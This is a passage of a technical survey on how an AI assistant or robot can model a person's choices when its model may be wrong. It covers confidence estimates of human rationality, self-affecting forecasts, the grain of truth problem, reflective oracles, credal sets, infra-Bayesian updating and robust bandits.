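*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to a robot that learns a person's objectives. The robot arm carried a cup from a shelf to a table. It modelled people as caring about some combination of three things: efficient movement, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. The robot estimated the weights on these aims together with $\beta$. If no combination explained what a person did, every combination ended up with a low $\beta$.

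Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate objectives by guiding the robot arm by hand. When the objective was to protect the laptop, the robot inferred it with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. They then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, an objective outside the robot's hypotheses. The robot had low confidence in every objective it considered, as intended. But when people themselves started from a different position, some paths that kept the cup away from them also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred from these with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

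The robot also had trouble identifying an objective that its model included. The mathematically best way to keep the cup near the table was to lower it immediately, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, and the robot clearly identified the objective only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

For corrections during a movement, Bobu and colleagues needed a faster method. Their robot compares the person's push $u$ with $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about:

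$$\hat\beta \;=\; \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight on the person's effort. A push much stronger than necessary gives a low $\hat\beta$, which suggests that the person was trying to change something else. The robot then learns little or nothing from the push.

In a test with another 12 people, this method led to significantly smaller errors than learning from every push when the correction concerned a feature missing from the robot's model. When the model included the feature, the difference was not significant. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes but did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning something wrong but doesn't teach it what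 the person wanted.

In Bobu and colleagues' view, the biggest limitation of their work is that a wrong hypothesis may explain a person's behaviour fairly well, so the robot mistakes its own error for slight noise. This becomes more likely as the hypothesis class grows, because a larger class has more ways to fit a few observations by chance. Only more varied data can rule these explanations out. An assistant with a very flexible model of its user therefore needs more evidence to recognise that the model is wrong.

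### How long it takes to notice

In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculated how quickly such a robot could discover that its model had failed. They treated the robot's estimate as part of a system that changes with each observation, and worked backwards from the point where the robot was 90% sure that $\beta$ was 0. In their simulated bookshop, the robot modelled a person as walking to the door and observed them about twice a second.

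If the robot started undecided between $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the shortest possible time to detect that its model was wrong ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. At the simulated walking speed, the person could cover half a metre to 1.6 metres in that time. In open space near the door, walking away from the door was clear evidence against the model, but in a cramped corner, the few available directions were consistent both with walking to the door and with going somewhere else. Detection also took longer if the robot started out more confident in its model.

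These are best cases, in which the person moves in the way that exposes the error soonest. A real person may take much longer to expose it. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that robots should stay more cautious in confined spaces, where a wrong model can keep fitting what people do.

### Work since 2025

Researchers still use this method, and much of the progress has been in speed. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) estimated $\beta$ and the person's destination together, using thousands of simulated paths on a graphics processor. Their system could update its forecast for one person about 125 times a second. In a real room with five people, it made 11 updates a second, and the robot moved among them at an average of 0.7 metres per second.

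In the experiments, when several people were in the room, the wide forecasts covered most of the free space and made the robot too cautious, so Lu and colleagues ruled out fast movements from the forecasts for anyone standing still. There were some near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and real behaviour. They also noticed that people often changed their movements in response to the robot, which the forecasts did not account for.

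Other recent work changes how the robot represents unexplained behaviour. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) describes a robot that combines a model-based forecast with one in which every action is equally likely, and updates its estimate of whether the person is concerned about the danger. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) bases the safety margin on the size of forecasting errors. The robot simulates how people would move if it followed its current plan, measures the errors, adjusts the margin and plans again. This method allows for people's reactions as far as the simulation captures them, but still doesn't explain the errors.

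A richer model of the person can remove some of the errors. *AToM* (2025) models the person's beliefs about the robot, which change over repeated encounters. In a simulated doorway test, forecasts from a simpler model led to collisions in 7 of 15 rounds. These happened when the person was moving fast or meant to go first. With *AToM*'s forecasts, the robot waited when it needed to. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests treating a person as sometimes following a habit and otherwise choosing by the noisily rational rule. The planner then doesn't have to treat a habit as irrationality, but it still needs a description of the habit.

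### What a low confidence estimate leaves out

A low $\beta$ indicates that the model is failing, but not why. The person may have seen a spill, have an unknown destination or be pacing during a phone call. Bobu and colleagues say their robot can't distinguish between having the wrong list of possible objectives and people not choosing in the noisily rational way. The reason may not matter much for a drone that only has to avoid a collision, since keeping a greater distance is sensible in most of these cases, but it matters a lot for an assistant choosing between plans.

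Suppose the assistant applies the two-value method to the alternating person. In its model, accepting is worth 1 more to the person than declining, so it forecasts acceptance at 95% when $\beta$ is 3 and at 50% when $\beta$ is 0. After each answer, the weights move a tenth of the way back towards equality. They soon settle into a cycle, with confidence rising a little after each acceptance and falling after each refusal. Because the person switches answers every day, the forecast is 53% on the days they accept and 57% on the days they decline. The average loss is 1.07 bits a day, worse than with the wrong fixed rate of 0.6. The assistant is no longer nearly certain of a wrong model, but it still treats a perfectly regular habit as noise. It still proposes the bold plan every day and earns 5 on average instead of 7.5.

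A planner can respond to low confidence in ways other than widening the forecast. It can prepare for a whole set of probabilities instead of relying on one. Fisac and colleagues suggest re-estimating the model's other parameters when confidence drops, and Bobu and colleagues suggest asking the person or switching to a larger class of models. For the alternating person, one extra model would be enough. A model in which the person reverses their previous answer 95% of the time, added with a starting weight of one in a thousand, would overtake the others in about 11 days. The assistant could then predict the person almost perfectly, as long as they keep alternating once it starts to plan around the habit.

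## When the person responds to the prediction or to the planner's policy

A person who accepts every second plan may stop doing so once the assistant starts to plan around the habit. If the person's refusals are just noise, occurring on 40% of days for reasons unrelated to the assistant, a 60% forecast of acceptance stays right whether or not the person hears it. But if the person reacts to forecasts, each new forecast can change the acceptance rate it predicts, and collecting more data does not solve this.

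### Someone who wants to defeat the forecast

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that some choices are unpredictable in principle. He imagined a person who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option they get. For example, accepting might be worth 3 and declining 1, while surprising the predictor is worth more than 2. The person also knows everything the predictor knows and has time to work out what follows from it. If that information implied that the person would accept, the person would infer this and decline. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none at all.

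Announcing a forecast can make it false, and a forecaster can avoid this by keeping quiet. Scriven makes the stronger claim that a person can defeat even an unannounced forecast by reconstructing it. Actions can also reveal a forecast. In one of his examples, an insurer refuses to cover a driver with a bad record, and the driver infers that the insurer expects another accident. The driver may then take more care and prove the insurer wrong.

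The assistant reveals its forecast in the same way, since a person who knows its rule for proposing the bold plan learns something about the forecast from every proposal. The forecast stays private only if nothing the person sees depends on it. For example, the assistant could write down a forecast each morning and then toss a coin to choose the plan. This would test the forecasts fairly, but the assistant would not benefit from them.

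Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, point out that a predictor can't outwit Scriven's contrary person by reversing its prediction, because the person defeats whatever prediction the predictor finally settles on. Their own objection concerns computing time. To predict the person, the predictor has to work through the person's reasoning, which includes the person's attempt to work through the predictor's. The person has the same problem in reverse. How much computation each needs therefore depends on how much the other does, and there may be no amounts that let both finish.

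Scriven's argument works only if the assistant and the person both finish working out the prediction. If only the assistant finishes, the person doesn't learn the prediction in time and the assistant succeeds. If the assistant doesn't finish, it has to guess, but a faster assistant might have finished. Giving the person unlimited time does not fix the argument, because the assistant could have unlimited time too. Then neither would ever finish, unless some amounts of time were enough for both.

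I find this reply convincing against Scriven's conclusion that some people are unpredictable to every predictor. Lewis and Richardson accept the weaker conclusion that for every predictor there could be a person it cannot predict. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) describes how to construct such a person. Given any rule that forecasts the probability of acceptance from past behaviour, the person accepts whenever the forecast is one half or less, and declines otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least one half every day, however much data the rule has.

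This person needs access to the forecasts, or enough information to reproduce them. Few users could reproduce the output of a large neural network from memory, but a spammer with a copy of a filter can test messages on it. Someone without access can still choose by tossing a coin, which makes each answer hard to guess, but a forecast of 50% would then be correct.

Scriven thought that a contrary person could defeat statistical forecasts just as easily. If the predictor expects some type of choice $r$% of the time, the person can make it $(100-r)$% of the time. But this rule fails when the forecast is 50%, because the person then makes that choice 50% of the time, as predicted.

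### When an announced forecast can come true

Economists and philosophers argued about whether a public forecast could account for its own effect on the outcome. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the dispute to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that correct public forecasts were impossible. Karl Popper later called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". Contrary to Morgenstern, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in the same year, showed that a correct public forecast exists under certain conditions.

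Let $R(p)$ be the true probability of acceptance after the assistant announces the probability $p$. The announcement comes true if

$$R(p) = p$$

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of $R$. Suppose the person becomes less willing to accept as the announced probability of acceptance rises, so that $R(p) = 0.9 - 0.6p$. Announcing 90% would reduce acceptance to 36%. Setting $0.9 - 0.6p = p$ gives $p = 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625$. If the assistant announces 56.25%, the person accepts with that probability.

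The assistant can find this value without knowing the formula by announcing a rate, observing the result and announcing that next. If it starts at 90%, the sequence begins 90%, 36%, 68%, 49%, 61%. Each error is 60% as large as the one before, so the announcements settle at 56.25%. This procedure can fail even when a correct forecast exists. With Scriven's rule, $R(p) = 1 - p$, the correct forecast is 50%, but an assistant that starts at 90% alternates between 90% and 10% forever. An assistant that wants acceptance may also do better with an inaccurate forecast. In the first example, announcing 0% would raise acceptance to 90%, compared with 56.25% under the accurate forecast.

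No announced forecast can match the true probability for the contrary person who declines exactly when the forecast is above 50%. Announcing a forecast above 50% makes that probability 0, and announcing one of 50% or less makes it 1.

If $R$ is continuous, some prediction $p$ satisfies $R(p) = p$. The gap $R(p) - p$ cannot be negative at $p = 0$, because a probability cannot be below 0, and it cannot be positive at $p = 1$. A continuous gap must therefore be zero at some $p$ from 0 to 1. The contrary person has no such prediction because their $R$ jumps from 1 to 0 at one half, so the gap goes from positive to negative without being zero. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the continuous case to forecasts of several quantities at once.

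Some announcement will come true even if the person's response is very steep, as long as it has no jump. For example, if the person's acceptance rate fell steadily from 100% to 0% as the announcement rose from 49% to 51%, an announcement of 50% would come true. The noisily rational model in the previous section also gives continuous responses if the values of the options change continuously with the forecast.

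Scriven objected that real responses may not be continuous. In an election, they may jump at 50%, where the forecast changes from defeat to victory. Suppose 52% of voters support a candidate, but 5% of all voters will desert the candidate if a forecast predicts victory. A forecast of victory then produces 47%, and a forecast of defeat produces 52%, so both are wrong. With initial support of 58%, the same desertions would leave 53%, and a forecast of 53% would come true. A jump therefore rules out a correct forecast only if it is large enough and in the wrong place. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public forecast may also not exist in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

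The planner's own policy can create a jump. Suppose the person never sees a forecast but tires of bold plans, accepting 80% of them when they are rare and 40% when they come every day. If the planner estimates acceptance at above one half, it proposes the bold plan daily, and acceptance falls to 40%. If it estimates acceptance at below one half, it proposes the bold plan only occasionally, to check, and acceptance rises to 80%. No estimate is stable under this policy. If acceptance falls steadily as bold plans become more frequent, proposing them on a random three quarters of days would keep acceptance at 50%. At that rate bold and safe plans are worth the same, so the planner has no reason to change the mix.

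Randomizing can also help a forecaster pass statistical tests, but its forecasts may still miss predictable behavior. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, published in 2025, shows that forecasters can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions influence them. This can hold even for the contrary person because the paper uses ideas from outcome indistinguishability, which judges forecasts by whether a chosen set of tests can distinguish them from what happens. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin each day to decide whether to announce 50% or 51%. The contrary person accepts after the lower figure and declines after the higher one. Over many days, the average forecast is 50.5% and the acceptance rate is about 50%, so a test that compares averages would show almost no error. But an observer who knew the person's rule could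 predict every answer from the day's announcement.

### When the person is learning too

So far, the person's way of reacting has stayed the same, but a person may also learn how the assistant behaves and adjust to it. Suppose the two play a guessing game once a day. The assistant guesses whether the person will accept, and the person answers without seeing the guess. The assistant scores a point if it guesses correctly, and otherwise the person does. Economists call this game matching pennies. It has only one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing only their own. In it, both players choose at random with equal probability.

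*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which two learners come to predict each other. The players repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs, choose the best strategy given their beliefs, and update those beliefs by Bayes' rule. If each player's beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other actually uses, the players' forecasts of future play become accurate and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. This positive probability, which economists call a "grain of truth", plays the same role as the starting weight $w$ in the guarantee for a single Bayesian learner, except that both players need it.

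It is hard to give both the assistant and the person an accurate model of each other. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) considers two players who each assume that the other chooses at some fixed but unknown rate. If the person accepted at a fixed rate, the assistant would learn it. But an assistant that believes the rate is 60% should guess "accept" every time, and should switch to "decline" if its estimate falls below one half. Its guesses therefore depend on the past, which contradicts the person's model of it. The person is also learning, so their answers contradict the assistant's model in the same way.

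A forecast can match a person's average behaviour and still miss a predictable pattern, as with the person who alternates. In matching pennies, when each player responds to how often the other has chosen heads or tails, those frequencies approach 50%, and so do the players' forecasts. But anyone who knew both players' rules and the history could usually say exactly what each would do next.

The grain of truth problem is to find a broad class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who are uncertain which member of the class they face. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain that this is difficult because a strategy that does well against every opponent in a class may itself fall outside the class. If the assistant uses such a strategy with a person whose own strategy is in the class, the assistant's problem is realizable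 (the class contains the strategy it faces), but the person's is not.

Nachbar showed in 1996 that this happens in a wide range of games. For any deterministic strategy the assistant uses in the guessing game, the person has an opposing strategy, which is to work out the assistant's guess and do the opposite, so the assistant loses every day. If the assistant could learn to predict that opponent, it would abandon its strategy. A strategy can therefore be optimal only if the assistant's beliefs prevent it from learning to predict the opponent that beats it. But the opposing strategy is a simple variation on the original, so a class of strategies that contains the original, treats the players alike and allows simple changes, such as swapping two actions, will also contain the opposing strategy.

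Randomizing does not remove the conflict, because a mixture is optimal only if each deterministic strategy in it is also optimal, and Nachbar assumes that the class contains at least one of those strategies. The theorem covers games in which neither player has a strategy that is always at least as good as the alternatives, if the players are impatient enough. It holds for matching pennies at any level of patience. The 2003 paper, which calls the opposing strategy an "evil twin", extends the result to players who randomize and are only approximately optimal.

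Making the assistant more sophisticated therefore does not solve the problem by itself. If both players consider only opponents who remember a fixed number of days, whether ten or a hundred, and can learn to predict any of them, their best responses will need a longer memory than that. Nachbar concludes that learning may succeed for careful, open-minded players but is not guaranteed to.

### When rational players cannot predict each other

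Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that prediction is certain to fail in some games between perfectly rational players, whatever their starting beliefs and however they learn. The result covers two-player games like matching pennies, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions. Before play starts, each payoff changes by a small random amount. Each player sees only their own payoffs and learns only from the actions they observe. If the random changes are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium.

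A player learns to predict if the average squared difference between their forecasts and the other player's actual probabilities shrinks to zero, which doesn't require guessing each action correctly.

In the simplest case, both players care only about the current day. Suppose both forecast well and the assistant is sure to guess "accept". The person foresees this and declines, but then the assistant should have foreseen that and guessed "decline". Both can forecast well only if at least one of them randomizes, and a perfectly rational player randomizes only when two actions are worth exactly the same to them.

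Suppose that fooling the assistant is worth 1.02 to the person when they accept and 0.987 when they decline. If the person expects the assistant to guess "accept" with probability $q$, they are indifferent only when

$$1.02\,(1-q) = 0.987\,q$$

This requires $q$ to be about 0.5082. The person's learning rule produces one forecast after each history. There are only countably many possible histories, while the payoffs can take any value in a continuous range, so the probability that a forecast ever exactly equals the required value is zero. Foster and Young extend the proof to patient players, who might use more complicated strategies.

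This proof, like the example of the contrary person, depends on a sharp switch. A perfectly rational player goes from always accepting to never accepting when the difference in value changes sign, but a noisily rational person changes gradually. With $\beta = 3$ and a difference of 0.01, they choose the better option only about 50.7% of the time. Foster and Young's argument does not apply here, because such a person randomizes without being exactly indifferent. This removes the step that made failure certain, though it doesn't prove that an assistant could learn to predict them. Economists have found learning rules that lead to equilibrium in every finite game. Foster and Young's theorem implies that players who use such rules cannot always be perfectly rational.

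### Reflective oracles

If the assistant predicts the person by simulating them, and the person predicts the assistant in the same way, the simulations may never end. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that avoids this regress. A program can query it on whether another program's probability of giving a certain output is above some threshold, even if that program also consults the oracle. When the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

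A program can query the oracle about whether its own probability of accepting is above one half, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite "yes" would make it decline and a definite "no" would make it accept, so both answers would be wrong. If the oracle returns "yes" half the time, the program accepts half the time, which puts its probability exactly at the threshold, where a random answer is allowed. The contrary person made every announcement false because each one stated a definite number. The oracle gives only a random yes or no, which allows probabilities between the two extremes that the program's response would otherwise jump between.

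*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used reflective oracles to construct a class of environments that contains Bayesian learners who consider every environment in it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrected and extended this work. Its class contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for players with any reasonable beliefs over the class. In a known repeated game, such players eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the present end up choosing almost at random.

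This is consistent with the impossibility results, which rest on assumptions that do not hold in Wyeth and colleagues' setting. Nachbar assumed that for each randomizing strategy, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that chooses only among the same actions. Wyeth and colleagues' class violates this condition. Foster and Young's argument needs payoffs that can take any value in a continuous range, while Wyeth and colleagues allow only payoffs that a program can compute. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs and can make two actions worth exactly the same.

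No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle. A program can compute closer and closer approximations to a suitable oracle, but it cannot determine how close they are. All the players also consult the same oracle, which makes their beliefs about one another consistent. An assistant and its user share nothing like this. Kosoy and Pathak, writing in October 2026, still call the grain of truth problem open, whereas Wyeth and colleagues describe their result as a full solution. They seem to disagree about what counts as a natural class of strategies. For an assistant that has to run on a real computer, I think "open" is the better description.

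Meulemans and colleagues recently applied the same idea to prediction more broadly. They proved that an oracle exists for a predictor whose models can include the predictor itself.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, asked whether such a predictor can learn part of a process when it has no good model of the rest. For example, the person might react unpredictably on odd days but always repeat the previous day's answer on even days. Solomonoff induction is an idealized Bayesian method that gives simpler hypotheses more starting weight. Its ordinary form can fail to learn the even-day rule, but the version with a reflective oracle learns it.

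The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the repetition rule on even days and copies the predictor's own forecasts on odd days. The oracle allows the class to include this hypothesis. The predictor and the hypothesis have the same loss on odd days, and the hypothesis has no loss on even days. Since the predictor's total loss can exceed that of the hypothesis by only a fixed number of bits, the predictor's total loss on even days never exceeds that number. This holds even if the person chooses the odd-day answers to defeat the forecast.

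### People who only sometimes resist

These results give no reason to expect that forecasts of ordinary people will usually fail. Scriven accepted that people are often predictable even when they know the prediction, because they don't want to defeat it. Someone who uses an assistant to plan their day usually benefits when it predicts them well, while a poker player or someone committing fraud has an incentive to be hard to predict.

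Suppose the person sees the forecast and tries to defeat it on a random 5% of days. On the other days, they accept 80% of bold plans regardless of the forecast. If the assistant forecasts any chance of acceptance above 50%, the person accepts on 76% of days, so a forecast of 76% is correct. The bold plan is worth 7.6 on average, compared with 5 for the safe one. The assistant can make a correct forecast and has reason to prefer the bold plan as long as the person tries to defeat the forecast on fewer than 37.5% of days.

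## Planning without assigning the person a probability

The assistant in the last example could forecast correctly because it knew how often the person resisted. Suppose it knows only that the chance of acceptance lies between 0.2 and 0.9, and that this chance may change from day to day for reasons it can't observe. If it assumes the midpoint, 0.55, the bold plan has an expected value of 5.5, compared with 5 for the safe plan, so it proposes the bold plan. If it instead compares the plans at the least favourable point of the range, the bold plan's expected value falls to 2 while the safe plan's stays at 5, so it chooses the safe plan.

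### Credal sets and maximin choice

The range from 0.2 to 0.9 is a simple credal set, meaning a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its end points, and "convex" means that it includes every average of its members. A planner with credal set $K$ can value a plan by its lower expectation, the smallest expected payoff that any distribution in the set allows:

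$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_K[f] \;=\; \min_{P\in K}\,\mathbb{E}_P[f]$$

Here $f$ is the plan's payoff, which depends on the person's response. A maximin planner chooses the plan with the highest lower expectation. In the example, the lower expectation is 2 for the bold plan and 5 for the safe one, so the planner chooses the safe plan.

Models of this kind have a long history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). A classic argument for them comes from Daniel Ellsberg's example of two urns, which *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses as an illustration. The first urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. For either urn, people usually value a $100 bet on red as highly as one on black, but they value both bets less for the second urn. No single probability of red in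 the second urn explains this, because the values of the two bets would then add up to $100, as they do for the first urn. A credal set of probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 explains it, because each bet then has a lower expectation of $40.

A range of probabilities can also be the right description of a person when data is plentiful. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. If a person accepted and declined in this pattern, their overall acceptance rate would keep swinging between about one third and two thirds. At the end of each long run, an assistant that estimated a fixed rate would assign a probability of about two thirds to the answer the person had just been giving, and the person would then give only the other answer for the whole next run.

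Choosing between plans at random can raise the guaranteed expected value. Suppose one plan is worth 10 if the person accepts and nothing otherwise, another is worth 10 if they decline and nothing otherwise, and the chance of acceptance is between 0.2 and 0.8. Each plan alone guarantees an expected value of only 2, but tossing a coin between them guarantees 5. Randomizing does not help with the bold and safe plans, because the safe plan is better at the low end of the range, so any chance of choosing the bold plan lowers the guarantee.

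### A rule for half the days

A credal set can also specify one part of a person's behaviour precisely and leave another part open. In an interview with Filan, Kosoy described an endless sequence of zeros and ones in which half the bits follow a rule. For example, every even-numbered bit might be 0, while the odd-numbered bits may follow any pattern or none. The matching hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which the even-numbered bits are 0 with probability 1. This set includes distributions that no computer could calculate, so a learner can be right about the even-numbered bits without any model of the odd-numbered ones.

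A Bayesian learner can't do this, because each of its models gives a probability to the whole sequence. In Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a later interview, Kosoy pointed out that a poor fit on the odd bits can stop the learner from learning the even bits as well.

This can happen to the assistant if the person accepts 90% of bold plans on even days and does something on odd days that the assistant has no model for. Suppose the assistant considers two models. Model A predicts 90% acceptance every day, and model B predicts 40% on even days and 20% on odd days. The assistant proposes the bold plan for 20 days, and the person accepts on nine of the ten even days and declines on all ten odd days. The even days favour model A by 246 to 1, but the odd days favour model B by about a billion to 1, so model B leads by more than four million to 1. The assistant then expects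 only 4 from the bold plan on even days, so it plays safe every day and earns 5. It could average 7 by proposing the bold plan on even days and the safe plan on odd days.

With credal sets, the assistant would compare two partial hypotheses, "90% on even days" and "40% on even days", which both leave the odd days open. It can score each by the highest probability that any distribution in its set gives to the record. Both sets contain a distribution that matches the odd days perfectly, so the odd days cancel out and the correct rule leads by 246 to 1. Under that rule, the bold plan guarantees 9 on even days and 0 on odd days. The maximin planner alternates between the plans and averages 7, whatever the person does on odd days.

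A careful Bayesian could avoid the first failure by combining every even-day rule with every odd-day rule, because the odd days would no longer affect the comparison between even-day rules. But the designer would have to know in advance which days were regular. The assistant would also still have a definite forecast for the odd days, and someone who understood it could exploit it.

Gelb illustrates that risk with a betting game. Two questions each have a 50% chance of the answer "yes". An opponent who can predict both the answers and the player's bets chooses which question to ask. A correct bet wins \$1.10 and a wrong one loses \$1. A Bayesian who thinks the choice of question has nothing to do with the answers expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But three quarters of the time, the player would be wrong on at least one question, and the opponent asks that one, so the player loses an average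 of 47.5 cents per bet. A player whose credal set leaves the opponent's choice open declines to bet, because every bet has a negative lower expectation.

### Updating without abandoning a good plan

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism as a theory of learning and planning with such sets. Its main technical problem was how to update a set after an observation. The obvious method, updating each distribution separately and then looking for the worst case again, can make a planner abandon its own best plan. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Appel and Kosoy wrote under the screen names Diffractor and Vanessa, shows this with a coin-flipping game.

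Suppose good and bad nights are equally likely, and the assistant can see how the person slept. It has two models of the person and no basis for giving them probabilities. In the first, the person accepts every bold plan after a good night and 30% of them after a bad night. In the second, these rates are reversed. Proposing the bold plan every day averages 6.5 under either model, which is the highest average the assistant can guarantee. Proposing it only after good nights averages 7.5 under the first model but 4 under the second.

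Then the person has a good night. If the assistant updates each model separately, the bold plan is worth 10 under the first model and 3 under the second. The bold plan now guarantees only 3, so the assistant switches to the safe plan. It would do the same after a bad night. It therefore chooses the safe plan every day and earns 5, although it had a plan that guaranteed 6.5.

The separate updates leave out what each model implies for the night that did not happen. Infra-Bayesianism keeps this information by replacing each probability distribution with an affine measure, or a-measure. An a-measure consists of a distribution $\mu$ multiplied by a scale $\lambda$, plus a constant $b$. It values a payoff $f$ at

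$$a(f) \;=\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

An infradistribution $\Psi$ is, in the simplest cases, a set of a-measures, and its lower expectation is the smallest value that any of them gives:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f] \;=\; \inf_{a\in\Psi} a(f)$$

Let $L$ equal 1 on the histories that agree with the observation and 0 on the others, and let $g$ be the payoff under the planner's policy. The update is then

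$$(\lambda\mu,\; b)\;\mapsto\;\bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\bigr)$$

The first part keeps only the histories that are still possible, without rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. The second part adds the expected payoff from the histories that the observation ruled out. A final step rescales the whole set so that a constant payoff of 0 has value 0 and a constant payoff of 1 has value 1. This doesn't change which plan is best.

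If the assistant's policy is to propose the bold plan after bad nights, the constant after a good night is 1.5 under the first model (half of 3) and 5 under the second (half of 10). The bold plan is then worth $5 + 1.5 = 6.5$ under the first model and $1.5 + 5 = 6.5$ under the second. The safe plan is worth $2.5 + 1.5 = 4$ under the first and $2.5 + 5 = 7.5$ under the second. The bold plan guarantees 6.5 and the safe plan guarantees only 4, so the assistant keeps to its original policy.

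With a single a-measure, the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. Kosoy told Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule in different mathematical terms. Infra-Bayesianism added a new formulation and a link to the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards.

### Learning which guarantee is available

An assistant usually doesn't know in advance what range of behaviour to expect. Kosoy's thesis turns this into a game between a learner and an adversary, which Kosoy and Pathak call a robust bandit. Each hypothesis $h$ assigns a credal set $h(x)$ to every plan $x$. At the start the adversary picks a true hypothesis $h^*$ and keeps it secret. Each day the learner picks a plan $x_t$, the adversary picks any distribution in $h^*(x_t)$, and the learner sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from it and receives the reward $r(x_t,y_t)$. The best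 guarantee available to someone who knew the true hypothesis is

$$V^* \;=\; \max_x\,\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)]$$

The learner's regret over $T$ days is the amount by which it falls short of that guarantee:

$$R_T \;=\; T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\right]$$

If the true range of acceptance is 0.2 to 0.9, then $V^*$ is 5 and an assistant that always plays safe has no regret. If the true range is 0.6 to 0.9, then $V^*$ is 6 and the same assistant loses 1 a day. The learner must find out which range is true, but it never needs to predict where in that range the person will be on a given day.

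One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights once a day. Residents make a steady average number of leisure trips, but how they divide them between the beach and the cinema is unpredictable and may depend on the lights. A small change in one light could suddenly change where people drive. The learner estimates the unknown average number of trips without assigning probabilities to how residents divide them. Kosoy proved that the learner's regret, or total shortfall, grows roughly as the square root of the number of days, so the average shortfall per day shrinks towards zero.

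That result left open how much computing the learner needs. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave a learner that runs in polynomial time for one class of problems and has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. In this class, the possible plans and the possible outcomes each form a ball in a space of any dimension, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations linking the plan to the average outcome. Where the equations don't fully determine that average, the adversary can choose it from the values they allow.

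The learner keeps an ellipsoid containing the combinations of plan and average outcome that it treats as possible. It picks the plan with the best worst case within the ellipsoid and repeats it. The ellipsoid starts small, so these worst cases are optimistic at first. If the average outcome stays close to the ellipsoid, the plan's reward is nearly as high as the learner expected. If the average moves clearly outside, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about $\log T$ of them. A simpler version, which checks the average only after blocks of fixed length, has regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The AI model GPT-6 Astra improved this to $\sqrt{T}$, starting from Kosoy and Pathak's notes. Over 10,000 days, ignoring constants, this reduces regret from about 464 to 100. No learner can do better than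 order $\sqrt{T}$, because these problems include an older class with that limit.

Kosoy and Pathak also found that small generalizations make the problem NP-hard, so a fast learning algorithm for them would give fast solutions to many problems that have no known fast method. One such generalization lets the outcomes form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball. This matters for modelling people because the probability distributions over a fixed list of responses form a simplex. If a person can only accept or decline, the simplex is a line segment, which is also a ball, so the difficulty doesn't arise. The problem also becomes NP-hard if the set of plans can be a general polytope or the equations can take a slightly more complicated form. In these cases even finding the best plan for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a case in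 which planning is easy but learning is hard.

### The first experiments

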